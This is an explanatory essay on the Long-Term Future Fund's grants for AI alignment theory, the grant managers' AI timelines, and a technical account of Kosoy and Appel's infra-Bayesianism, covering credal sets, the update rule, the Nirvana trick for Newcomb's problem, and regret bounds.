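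A funder who offers tenure doesn't need to predict when a particular project will produce results. If a good researcher finds something useful about once a decade, a funder who supports ten of them can expect about one useful finding a year, without knowing whose it will be. But the funder still has to believe there will be time to use the findings. A funder who expected powerful AI within three years would have much less reason to offer tenure for basic theory, however good the researcher.

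The argument also depends on the funder having judged the earlier work correctly. A long record in physics or medicine often includes results that outsiders have tested or used, but in agent theory it consisted largely of papers and posts that other alignment researchers admired. Hubinger, for example, cited his favourite post by Wentworth. If members of one school overrated each other's work, tenure would extend that mistake to their future work.

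Daniel Eth, another guest manager, described a related danger in the same report, using the example of Tegan McCaslin, an independent researcher on AI forecasting who was receiving her third grant. He wrote that the largest risk for people who work alone for years is that their research drifts away from the field's concerns and produces almost nothing of value. They also get less feedback than people in organisations. He saw no sign of drift in McCaslin's work but suggested that she share more of it unfinished. The same advice would also suit a theorist with tenure, because the funder has agreed in advance not to ask whether the topic is exciting.

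### Short grants, repeated reviews

The agent theory grants with a stated length ran from three months to two years. There is better evidence that the managers wanted regular chances to stop funding than that they wanted practical results within that time. According to *Long-Term Future Fund*, a manager explained in December 2020 that the fund sought occasional large successes and would support projects likely to fail, but would not renew a grant that was clearly not working. When grantees reapplied, the managers evaluated their past work in detail and tended to set a higher bar for renewal.

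Habryka had described such a review in April 2019. He wrote in *Long-Term Future Fund* that if McCaslin asked for more money after six months, he would want to read much more of her research and understand how she had chosen her questions. He did not say the research had to have proved useful by then. Practical matters set the length of other grants. Turner's first request followed his university's calendar, and the fund's annual budget was too small for large commitments. Habryka pointed out in the question session that funding three organisations at $500,000 a year each would have used up almost all of it.

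Habryka did not mention, in his reasons for renewing Turner's funding, whether anyone had used Turner's work to make a system safer. A short grant is therefore almost no evidence of how soon the fund managers expected the research to be useful.

Having to reapply every year may still affect the research, because a theorist who needs results every year will be tempted to choose problems that yield a publishable theorem in that time. Hubinger's tenure gave researchers a free choice of topic, but not the security that also lets an academic with tenure spend five years on a problem without asking permission.

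### What the grantees hoped to achieve

Turner's 2019 application contains two ways his research could make AI safer. The more direct one was his impact measure, attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could achieve other goals. He believed it made major progress in explaining what impact is and how to limit it in a working agent. If he was right, engineers could in principle have built the penalty into a system as soon as they had a practical version.

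The slower route was his planned work on corrigibility and mild optimisation, which he hoped would lay the groundwork for understanding several problems at once. He believed such clear understanding would make good outcomes more likely. The application, as quoted in *Long-Term Future Fund*, gives no timeline for either route. In 2021 Habryka wrote that Turner might finish formalising his work on impact measures with the third grant. None of the write-ups comes closer to giving an end date, and Habryka's comment was about finishing the mathematics, not applying it.

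Habryka quoted nothing from Kosoy's applications. The stated aim of her first grant, a mathematical theory of AGI and its alignment, was much more ambitious than either of Turner's. To get from a complete theory to a safe system, somebody would have to find an algorithm that meets the theory's conditions and is practical to run, then persuade a developer to use it in place of whatever already works. Each step could take years, and some might be impossible.

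Habryka's own justification in 2023 required much less. If Kosoy's work only had to clear up other people's confusions, part of the theory might be enough, and that part might help well before the whole was finished, possibly decades before. A manager who expected only deconfusion could support Kosoy without believing she would ever complete her theory.

### How soon did they expect powerful AI?

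The managers could not wait indefinitely, because a theory of how to build safe AI is of little use after someone has built an unsafe one. The clearest statement about timing comes from the December 2020 question session in *Long-Term Future Fund*, where one manager described himself as an AI researcher with a background in finance, which fits Gleave. He gave about a 40% chance that a new or very young company would be the first to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He explained that he did not expect transformative AI particularly soon, and that Google was only 21 years old. If it arrived within twenty years, he would lower his estimate to perhaps 20%.

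These two figures put a limit on how likely he thought it that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years. Call that probability q, and let x be the chance of a new company winning if it took longer. Then

0.4 = 0.2q + x(1 − q).

Since x can't exceed 1, q can't exceed 0.75. A more plausible x of 0.6 gives a q of 0.5. The questioner had asked for a quick gut feeling, so the result is only a rough guide to one manager's opinion.

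It is close to a well-known forecast of the time. In *two year update on my personal ai timelines*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) recalls that her September 2020 draft report gave transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and was not one of the fund's managers. A manager who agreed with her when approving Kosoy's first grant could have allowed sixteen years for the theory to be developed and still given it about an 85% chance of arriving before transformative AI.

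The managers did think several years ahead about people and institutions. One guessed in the same session that in three to seven years safety organisations would be growing faster than the supply of new talent, and saw grants to individuals partly as a way to support people until then. The fund had no official strategy for the next three to ten years. Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, suggested $15 million a year in good grants by 2025 as a plausible goal, which is a target for spending rather than results.

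None of the six write-ups connects the research to a forecast of this kind. In 2023, Habryka approved another two years of support for Kosoy. That year he mentioned the sudden prominence of AI risk only in the write-up on Turner, where he wondered whether it would bring more money or more competition for jobs. He did not say whether it had changed how long he was willing to wait.

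## What does infra-Bayesianism say?

Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent use hypotheses that describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent judges each policy by the worst outcome that a hypothesis allows. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, published the theory on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research, in August 2020, starting with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Kosoy had almost all of the ideas, while Appel worked out the proofs and did the writing, over about five months. The Long-Term Future Fund made its first grant to Kosoy about three months after the first post, so the fund could only have paid for the theory's further development.

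When Filan (2021) interviewed Kosoy about infra-Bayesianism, she had worked in software engineering for more than fifteen years and in alignment research for about five. She and Appel now call the notation in their posts obsolete and refer newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), which uses a simpler version of the mathematics.

### A world too large for any hypothesis

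An agent in the real world almost certainly faces nonrealizability. The world contains the agent itself, along with people and machines at least as complicated as it is, and an exact hypothesis would have to reproduce all their calculations. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) mentions self-modifying agents and agents that deal with other agents as cases where this matters for AI safety.

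More computing power does not remove the difficulty. For any program that predicts a sequence of bits by giving a probability to each possible next bit, a slightly larger program can run the predictor, check which value it rates as less likely, and output that value. The predictor then never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it does no better than guessing, even though the sequence follows an exact rule. Adding this rule to the predictor's hypotheses only creates a new predictor, which another program can defeat in the same way.

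Ordinary Bayesian learning has a strong guarantee when the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. If the true hypothesis h starts with weight w, the learner gives data x a probability of at least w × P(x | h), because its probability for x is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses. Predictions are commonly scored by −log₂ P(x), where lower is better. The learner's score is therefore at most log₂(1/w) worse than the score of someone who knew h from the start. If w is 1/1,000, the limit is about 10 bits over the whole future. If the learner's hypotheses don't include the true one, w is 0 and the guarantee gives no limit.

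This can go badly wrong for a sequence in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. Suppose a Bayesian starts by giving equal weight to two hypotheses. Under "pattern", even bits are always 0 and odd bits are 1 with probability 0.9. Under "noise", every bit is a fair coin toss. If the odd bits all happen to be 0 too, each pair of bits has probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 under "pattern" and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under "noise", so every pair multiplies the odds for "noise" by 2.5. After ten pairs, the odds are about 9,500 to 1. Although all ten even bits were 0, the Bayesian now thinks the next even bit is almost as likely to be 1 as 0.

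"Pattern" lost because it was wrong about the odd bits, even though it was right about the even ones. The Bayesian could add more hypotheses about the odd bits, but that will not help if they come from something too complicated to model. Infra-Bayesianism instead allows the hypothesis "every even bit is 0", which doesn't assign probabilities to the odd bits, so no sequence of odd bits can count as evidence against it.

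When Kosoy and Appel started, researchers already had good results on nonrealizable prediction. They had far fewer for reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect its later observations and rewards. Kosoy and Appel wanted to cover reinforcement learning because it is closer to what an AGI would face.

### Credal sets

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. The hypothesis about even bits corresponds to the set of all distributions over sequences that make every even bit 0 with certainty. Some distributions in this set make the odd bits fair coin tosses, others make them all 1, and others make them encode the works of Shakespeare. The agent does not assign probabilities to these distributions. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty.

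"Closed" means the set includes its limits. If a coin's chance of heads can be 0.41, 0.401, 0.4001 and so on, it can also be 0.4. "Convex" means the set includes every mixture of its members. If the chance can be 0.4 or 0.7, it can also be 0.55, which is the chance of heads when one of two such coins is picked with equal probability. Adding limits and mixtures is harmless because it never changes the worst expected reward. A mixture's expected reward lies between those of the distributions in it.

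The agent values an action a by its lowest expected reward over the credal set C:

V(a) = min E_μ[reward from a], over all μ in C.

The agent then chooses the action with the highest V. Kosoy and Appel nickname the minimum "Murphy", as though an opponent chose the distribution after seeing what the agent was going to do, but there need not be any such opponent. V is only a lower limit on the agent's expected reward, and the agent will usually earn more if nobody is working against it.

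An agent can bet on a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. Bet A pays 1 on heads, bet B pays 1 on tails, and option C pays 0.52 for certain. The agent may also take half a stake in each of A and B, which pays 0.5 however the coin lands.

| Option | Chance of heads 0.4 | Chance of heads 0.55 | Chance of heads 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
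| Half A, half B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

A Bayesian who thinks every chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.7 is equally likely uses the average, 0.55, and takes A. Under the worst-case rule, the best choice is C. No other division of the stake between A and B guarantees more than 0.5. If A's share is q, the mixture is worth 0.6 − 0.2q when the chance is 0.4 and 0.3 + 0.4q when it is 0.7, and the smaller of these is largest at q = 0.5.

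A Bayesian could also prefer C, for example by being sure that the coin is fair, but no Bayesian would agree with the worst-case agent about the price of every bet. The worst-case agent would pay at most 0.4 for A on its own and at most 0.3 for B on its own. It would pay up to 1 for both together, because the pair always pays exactly 1. A Bayesian with probability p for heads would pay up to p for A and 1 − p for B, and those prices always add up to 1. The worst-case agent's separate prices add up to only 0.7, and the missing 0.3 measures how much it doesn't know about the coin.

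### Why credal sets are not enough

The trouble starts when the agent learns something. The obvious approach is to update every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule and keep the results. An agent that does this can abandon a good plan halfway through, as Kosoy and Appel show with a small game. A fair coin lands, the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails", and then the agent receives a reward. There are two possible environments, and the agent has no probabilities for them:

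- In COPY, the agent gets 1 for naming the side that the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 on tails whatever it says. On heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" when the coin shows tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so any sensible plan includes it. Plans then differ only in what they say on heads. The expected rewards before the toss are as follows.

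| Plan for heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to say "tails" both times. The coin then lands heads. Both environments gave heads a probability of 0.5, so the obvious update leaves the agent with the same two environments. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0 for both answers. The agent is now indifferent to a choice that made a difference of 0.25 before the toss, although it has learned only that the coin landed heads, which its plan already allowed for.

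The mistake is to ignore the tails branch, where the agent would have earned 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS. Each branch has a probability of 0.5, so these rewards add 0.5 and 0.25 to the totals in the table. The higher reward on tails makes COPY less of a threat than REVERSE HEADS.

Kosoy and Appel's remedy is to keep this contribution as a constant. After heads, the agent stores COPY and REVERSE HEADS each with a weight of 0.5 for the branch it is in and a constant for the other branch, which is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. These values are the same as before the toss, so the agent sticks to its plan, a property decision theorists call dynamic consistency.

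The weights also record how well each distribution predicted the evidence. Suppose that one distribution gave an observation a probability of 0.5, another gave it 0.01, and the agent earns 1 whatever happens. Rescaling both weights to 1 would discard the strong evidence against the second distribution. Keeping the weights at 0.5 and 0.01 without adding constants would be worse. The agent's current branch would seem to be worth 0.5 under the first distribution and 0.01 under the second, so the worst case would come from the distribution that had just predicted badly. Adding the constants 0.5 and 0.99 brings both totals to 1, the correct value.

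### Infradistributions

The general theory makes these pairs its basic objects. A *measure* m assigns a non-negative amount to each outcome, like a probability distribution, but the amounts need not add up to 1. An *a-measure* is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure and b is a constant of at least 0. If f is a function that gives each outcome a reward between 0 and 1, the value of f under the pair is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of the rewards weighted by m. The value of f for a whole set H of pairs is again the worst case:

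E_H(f) = min (m(f) + b), over all (m, b) in H.

For technical reasons, the theory also lets m be negative in places as long as b is large enough to make up for it, so that m(f) + b never falls below 0. An *infradistribution* is a set H of such pairs that meets seven conditions:

1. H has at least one member.
2. H is closed.
3. H is convex.
4. H is upper complete: adding any permitted pair to a member of H gives another member of H.
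5. The minimal members of H, those that nobody could produce by adding a permitted pair to another member, have no negative amounts.
6. Small changes in f make only small changes in E_H(f), and the same limit on the size of these changes holds for every f.
7. A reward of 0 everywhere has the value 0, and a reward of 1 everywhere has the value 1.

The second, third and fourth conditions ensure that each hypothesis has only one representation. In the coin example, take the distribution with a 0.5 chance of heads and the constant 0. The same distribution with the constant 0.1 is worth exactly 0.1 more for every bet, so it can never be the worst case, and including it doesn't change the value of any bet. Upper completeness requires all such pairs to be included. Under these three conditions, two different infradistributions always assign different values to at least one reward function.

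Condition 7 plays the same role as the rule that probabilities add up to 1. The coin's credal set meets it with every constant at 0, because a certain reward of 1 is worth 1 whatever the coin's bias. An infradistribution that comes from a credal set in this way is called *crisp*. After the toss in the COPY game, the agent's beliefs are no longer crisp, because the two constants differ and a set of ordinary distributions can't represent that difference.

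Kosoy and Appel proved that an infradistribution is equivalent to a certain kind of function, which takes a reward function f and returns its value E_H(f). An ordinary probability distribution gives a *linear* function, in which half of A plus half of B is worth the average of the two. For an infradistribution, the function only has to be *concave*, meaning that a mixture is worth at least the average of its parts. In the coin example, A is worth 0.4 and B is worth 0.3, which averages 0.35, but half of each is worth 0.5. In this form, this is the only real difference between the two kinds of belief, which explains why so much of probability theory carries over, including versions of products, mixtures and Bayes' theorem.

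### The update rule

To update on an event, the agent needs the reward it would have earned if the event had not happened. Call this reward g. It depends on the outcome and on what the agent would have done. Write E(f, g) for the value of getting f if the event happens and g if it does not. The update changes each pair (m, b) as follows:

- the new measure is m restricted to the event, divided by P
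- the new constant is b + m(g outside the event) − E(0, g), divided by P

where P = E(1, g) − E(0, g). Subtracting E(0, g) removes the reward that the agent can count on from other branches in any case. P is the difference between the best and worst that could still happen to the agent's guaranteed value, and it takes the place of the event's probability.

In the COPY game, E(0, g) is the smaller of 0.5 and 0.25, which is 0.25. E(1, g) is the smaller of 0.5 + 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.25, which is 0.75. P is therefore 0.5. The weight on heads becomes 1 in both environments, and the constants become (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.5 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is now worth 1.5 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5 and it is still the better choice.

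This always works, for a simple reason. The value of f after the update is

(E(f, g) − E(0, g)) / P.

Neither E(0, g) nor P depends on what the agent does after the event. The update therefore subtracts one constant from the value of every continuation and divides the result by a second, positive constant, which can't change their order. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020), the third post in the sequence, proves the result for agents that act over many steps.

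With a single probability distribution, g adds the same amount to every option, so it cancels and leaves Bayes' rule. That is why Bayesians can ignore the branches that did not happen. With several distributions, g can add a different amount for each. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, a plainer account of the theory, describes g as how much one cares about what happens in cases the evidence has made unlikely, and shows that setting it to 0 gives something that looks very much like Bayes' rule.

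To be consistent, the agent has to know what it would have done in every situation that did not arise. Kosoy and Appel accept that real agents don't know this and offer the rule as a theoretical ideal. The rule also fails when P is 0, because it would divide by zero. P is 0 when nothing the agent can still do would change the worst case. Bayesian updating has a similar problem with events of probability 0.

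Statisticians and economists had studied sets of probabilities for decades under the name of imprecise probability. Kosoy and Appel found much of this literature only after working out parts of the theory themselves. At first they considered their update rule new, but Kosoy later acknowledged that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993. She now says the main novelty is combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory. This claim is more modest but still substantial, because the older work barely covered agents that learn by acting.

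### Newcomb's problem and the Nirvana trick

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Philosophers disagree about the right choice. Whatever the predictor has done, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, yet agents who take only the opaque box end up with far more money than those who take both.

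The problem fits poorly into standard models of reinforcement learning, in which the environment responds to an agent's actions but not to its policy. Kosoy and Appel handle this by defining one ordinary environment for each prediction. In one, the predictor has written "one box" and filled the opaque box. In the other, it has written "both" and left the box empty. At first, worst-case reasoning over these two environments wrongly leads the agent to take both boxes, because that earns at least $1,000, whereas taking one box could earn nothing, if the prediction was "both".

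In the Nirvana trick, the agent goes to an imaginary "Nirvana" and receives unbounded reward whenever its action contradicts the written prediction.

| Agent's choice | Prediction "one box" | Prediction "both" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | Unbounded | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes | Unbounded | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An infinite reward is never the worst case, so the minimum always comes from the environment where the prediction is correct. The agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. It doesn't expect to reach Nirvana, and the theory requires every hypothesis to include, for any policy, at least one possibility without Nirvana. Otherwise the agent might keep pursuing an infinite reward that does not exist.

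The trick requires a deterministic policy. An agent that took one box with probability 0.99 and both with probability 0.01 would have some chance of contradicting either prediction. Any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so both environments would look infinitely good. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat randomness as part of the environment. The agent can consult a random number generator, but the generator might be biased or broken, or somebody else might be able to read it.

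They also considered a less extreme Nirvana, which gives the maximum reward of 1 on every later step. This version makes the mathematics tidier and fits better with learning theory, but it covers fewer problems because a finite reward may be too small or arrive too late to rule out a wrong prediction. Appel later wrote that the Nirvana trick, which had begun as a "weird hack", follows naturally from the most elegant form of the mathematics.

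Even infinite reward for proving the prediction wrong fails with some perfect predictors. In one version of the problem, both boxes are transparent. One holds $1, and the other holds $100 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box on finding it full. A sensible policy is to take only that box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. But suppose the predictor expects the agent to take both whatever it sees. The box is then empty, so the agent takes both and gets $1. The prediction was wrong about what the agent would have done with a full box, but the box is empty, so the agent never proves it wrong and never reaches Nirvana. In the worst case, the sensible policy earns $1, the same as always taking both boxes.

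If the predictor makes even occasional mistakes, the agent will sometimes find the box full, contradict the prediction and reach Nirvana, so the trick works again. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls such problems *pseudocausal*, and those where a false prediction can permanently keep the agent from contradicting it *acausal*. It handles acausal problems by letting each hypothesis assign a set of outcomes directly to each policy, or by treating contradictions as possible events of infinitely small probability.

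With these additions, the agent acts much like one that follows updateless decision theory, which has long been popular among researchers at MIRI. An agent that follows this theory uses the policy it would have chosen before it observed anything. The two agents choose the same policies if the hypothesis contains only one environment that reacts to policies. If it contains several such environments, the infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the best worst case among them.

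These results depend on a limit to how much the distant future can influence the present. They allow a predictor that fills the box today only if the agent will take one box on each of the next 100 rounds, but not one that requires the agent to do so forever, because a change of policy in the millionth round would then change what happens today. Gelb's *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* defines the distance between two infinite histories as γᵗ, where t is the step at which they first differ, so histories that agree for a long time are close together. The limit on distant influence lets Kosoy and Appel prove that a best policy exists.

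Newcomb's problem shows what the agent does once it has the right hypothesis, but not how it would arrive at that hypothesis. For this reason, Kosoy and Appel describe their analysis of such puzzles as, in a sense, cheating. They thought it much more interesting to ask whether an agent that started with a broad prior and faced the same puzzle repeatedly would learn to solve it.

### Learning and regret

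Regret in infra-Bayesianism compares two worst cases. For a policy π and a hypothesis H, it is

R(π, H) = max V_H(π′) − V_H(π), over all policies π′

where V_H is the lowest expected reward that H allows. The benchmark agent knows that H is true but does not know the actual environment, which may be far too complicated for anyone to know. This is how the theory gets round nonrealizability: the agent competes only with what somebody could have guaranteed from the part of the truth that fits into a hypothesis.

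A collection of hypotheses is *learnable* if the agent can choose policies whose regret on every hypothesis in the collection shrinks to 0 as the discount factor γ approaches 1, meaning the agent becomes more patient. For this definition, Kosoy and Appel scale the rewards so that their total lies between 0 and 1. A *regret bound* is more informative because it limits how large the regret can be after a given time.

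The coin can illustrate both. Each day the agent chooses between bet A and the certain 0.52, and it sees the toss either way. The chance of heads never changes. Under the hypothesis "wide", it lies between 0.4 and 0.7, so the best guarantee is 0.52 a day. Under "high", it lies between 0.6 and 0.9, so A guarantees 0.6 a day. A simple policy is to take A whenever the share of heads so far is above 0.56 and the certain 0.52 otherwise.

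Under "high", the policy makes a mistake whenever the share of heads is 0.56 or lower. If the chance of heads is 0.6, the probability of this after n tosses is at most e^(−2n × 0.04²), by Hoeffding's inequality. Adding this up over all days gives at most about 313 expected mistakes. Each adds 0.08 to the regret, for a total of about 25. The regret is no larger if the chance of heads is higher, and under "wide" it is only about 3. The regret is therefore at most about 25 under either hypothesis, however long the betting lasts. Over 10,000 days, that averages at most about 0.0025 a day.

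The agent never has to decide which hypothesis is correct. If the chance of heads is 0.65, both hypotheses are true. The agent will soon take A almost every day and earn about 0.65 a day, more than either hypothesis guarantees. If the true environment fits several hypotheses in a learnable collection, a patient agent will do at least about as well as the best of their guarantees in the long run.

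*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves a general version of this. If a collection of hypotheses is learnable, an agent will learn the whole collection by following the best policy for a prior that gives every hypothesis in it some weight. Bayesian learning theory has the same result for ordinary environments. The theorem doesn't establish which useful collections are learnable or how quickly, and Kosoy and Appel left most of that to later work.

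Infra-Bayesianism is also no remedy for irreversible mistakes, such as the robot's fall down the lift shaft. Learnability rules such cases out.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

The obvious objection is that nobody should always plan for the worst. In the coin example, the agent turns down a bet that would earn 0.03 more on average if the chance of heads is 0.55. Real life has much worse possibilities, such as having a stroke or being hit by a meteor in the next few seconds, and somebody who thought only about those would never get anything done.

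Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis. Between hypotheses, it uses a prior and averages as a Bayesian would. If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ, a policy's overall value is

V(π) = Σ wᵢ Vᵢ(π).

Suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that the chance of heads is between 0.54 and 0.56. Under this hypothesis, A is worth 0.54. If this narrow range has a weight of 0.9 and the range from 0.4 to 0.7 has a weight of 0.1, A is worth 0.9 × 0.54 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.526, and the agent takes it instead of C. A and C are worth the same when the narrow range has a weight of about 0.86. An agent with good evidence about the coin can therefore be nearly as bold as a Bayesian.

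The average also keeps hopeless hypotheses from affecting the agent's choice. If the agent gives 5% weight to the hypothesis that anything at all may happen, including an immediate meteor strike, every policy has a worst case of 0 under that hypothesis, which therefore adds 0.05 × 0 to the value of each policy. Similarly, if a chess player's only hypothesis about the opponent is that the pieces move legally, defeat is always possible, so the hypothesis gives no reason to prefer one opening over another. Any more detailed hypothesis will determine the choice.

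A hypothesis of doom does have some influence on the agent's choices if it leaves a little room for action. If a meteor may strike but there is time to call family, calling might be worth 0.1 more than not calling. At a weight of 0.05, this adds 0.005 to the value of a call. The agent would call if doing so lost less than 0.005 of value under the other hypotheses, and would otherwise get on with its work, so the hypothesis hardly makes it too cautious.

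Kosoy judges each hypothesis by its worst case because doing so gives a guarantee. If the true environment satisfies a hypothesis in a learnable collection, a patient agent will eventually earn close to what that hypothesis guarantees, or more. Best-case reasoning gives no such assurance, since the best case may never happen. Newcomb's problem does not settle which rule is right, because an agent that looked at the best case, with an infinite penalty for contradicting a prediction, would also take one box.

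She also rejects the suggestion that an agent should plan for the average case. To calculate an average, the agent needs a probability distribution over complete worlds, and it can only handle worlds that take little computation. The real world takes too much, so the agent would start out certain of something false. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes only that the world has some simple properties that take little computation to check.

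These replies are convincing for an agent that makes similar decisions many times. It can place a few small bets on the odd-numbered bits of a sequence, continue if they pay and stop if they don't, and lose little by trying. The replies are weaker for a one-time decision. An agent with a single hypothesis about the coin and one chance to bet will take C regardless of how the bet was likely to turn out.

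The agent's performance also depends on the hypotheses people choose for it. It passes up good bets if the sets are too wide, but if they are too narrow, the truth may lie outside all of them, in which case the guarantees no longer hold. For example, if a coin's chance of heads is 0.35, bet A earns 0.35, less than the 0.4 that the range from 0.4 to 0.7 seemed to guarantee.

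## What was built on infra-Bayesianism, and who used it?

The founding posts left open which collections of hypotheses an agent can learn, and how quickly. Kosoy and her co-authors have since answered this for several simple kinds of decision problem, in papers that learning theorists outside alignment can read and check. Most of the theory's visible users are still her collaborators or people in alignment training programmes. The first experiment with an infra-Bayesian agent came in 2026, and the agent had only two options in each problem.

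### Agents inside the world they study

Kosoy's first large extension, in 2021, was infra-Bayesian physicalism. Her title for it, listed in LessWrong's index of posts, *Infra-Bayesianism*, describes it as a formal theory of naturalized induction, which means reasoning by an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. A physicalist agent forms hypotheses about the physical world and the computations that take place in it, including its own program, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner forms hypotheses about what it will observe and what reward it will get.

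One might also use such a theory to define which physical processes are agents and what they want. Kosoy's alignment proposal, in her April 2023 status report on her agenda, builds on this idea. Roughly, an AI would recognise its user as an agent, infer the user's goals and pursue them. For this to work, the definition must pick out the user rather than a thermostat or a company, and somebody has to find a practical algorithm for it. LessWrong lists an August 2022 proposal for a project to test the definition. Kosoy's papers from 2024 onwards address the more basic question of what an agent can learn when its hypotheses are incomplete, and they don't depend on the definition.

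### A bound for bandits

Kosoy (2024) studied bandits, one of the simplest learning problems, in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, her master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, and has to discover their rewards by trying them. In her version, each hypothesis gives every arm a credal set. In each round, the learner picks an arm, and an adversary who has seen all the earlier rounds picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's set for that arm. The learner then sees an outcome from that distribution and receives a reward.

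Regret is again the gap between what someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee and what the learner earns in the worst case, here summed over N rounds.

In one of Kosoy's examples, there are three possible outcomes, and only the third gives a reward, which is 1. The probabilities of the three outcomes form a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty of one outcome. Each arm confines the adversary to a straight line through the triangle's centre, and changing the arm rotates the line. The learner doesn't know the starting angle. If the line is parallel to the side opposite the third corner, every point on it gives the third outcome a probability of 1/3, so that arm guarantees an expected reward of 1/3. If the line runs through the third corner, it also reaches the middle of the opposite side, where the third outcome has probability 0, so that arm guarantees no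 reward. The learner has to find the best angle but doesn't have to predict which point on the line the adversary will choose.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that the evidence has not yet ruled out. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome allows it to discard a good part of the set. It is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what will happen under it. With suitable settings, its regret is at most

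Õ(R S⁻¹ D_Z² D_W^(5/6) √N + D_Z² C)

where Õ means that the formula leaves out constant factors and logarithms. The other symbols are:

- N, the number of rounds.
- D_Z, the dimension of the space of hypotheses, which is roughly the number of unknown quantities.
- D_W, the number of independent equations that a hypothesis imposes on an arm's average outcome.
- R, the size of the largest hypothesis in a norm that depends on the problem. It is large when the problem is badly scaled.
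- S, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the angle at which a hypothesis's set of average outcomes meets the edge of what is possible. If they meet at a glancing angle, S is small and the bound is large.
- C, the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward.

The bound grows with √N, so a hundred times as many rounds allow only about ten times as much total regret, and the average regret per round falls to about a tenth. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound because the algorithm only plays arms that are best under some hypothesis. The bound therefore applies even with infinitely many arms.

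The theorem covers a bandit version of "every even bit is 0". The outcome can be a sequence of n symbols, and a hypothesis can fix the probabilities of some symbols given the earlier ones and leave the others open. In this case, S is 1 and R is at most 4n, so neither loosens the theorem's bound much.

But the theorem requires the hypotheses to be equations. "The chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7" is an inequality, so the theorem does not cover even the earlier coin example of a credal set. Kosoy found that such hypotheses often led to poor regret bounds when the learner saw only its reward. A learner with a few arms can use older algorithms for adversarial bandits, but their regret grows with the number of arms.

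### From single choices to longer tasks

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) moved from bandits to a much wider class of problems. In each round, the learner can now choose a policy for an episode of many steps, such as a robot's attempt to tidy a room. They suggest describing the robot's movements with ordinary probabilities and the people in the room with sets of probabilities, since people may react to the robot in ways that nobody can model well.

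Their general bound for N rounds is

Regret(N) ≤ 2N × dec(ε) + α + 2Nδ, with ε = √(β/N).

dec(ε) is based on a measure that Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for ordinary reinforcement learning. It is the reward per round that the learner may have to give up because some hypotheses are still too similar to its current estimate, and ε sets how similar they have to be. β limits the total error of the learner's estimates, α limits how far they overstate its rewards, and δ is the chance that these limits fail. If dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and good enough estimates are available, the problem is learnable. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep the regret below N raised to a fixed power less than 1.

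The estimates come from something like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor with some wealth, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds were often far from what a true hypothesis allows, that hypothesis would keep winning until its wealth exceeded the total, which is impossible. Another bettor profits when the market overstates the learner's rewards. With a finite list of hypotheses, the total error is at most ln(2 × number of hypotheses / δ), which is close to the limit for Bayesian updating with ordinary hypotheses, so using incomplete hypotheses adds very little prediction error.

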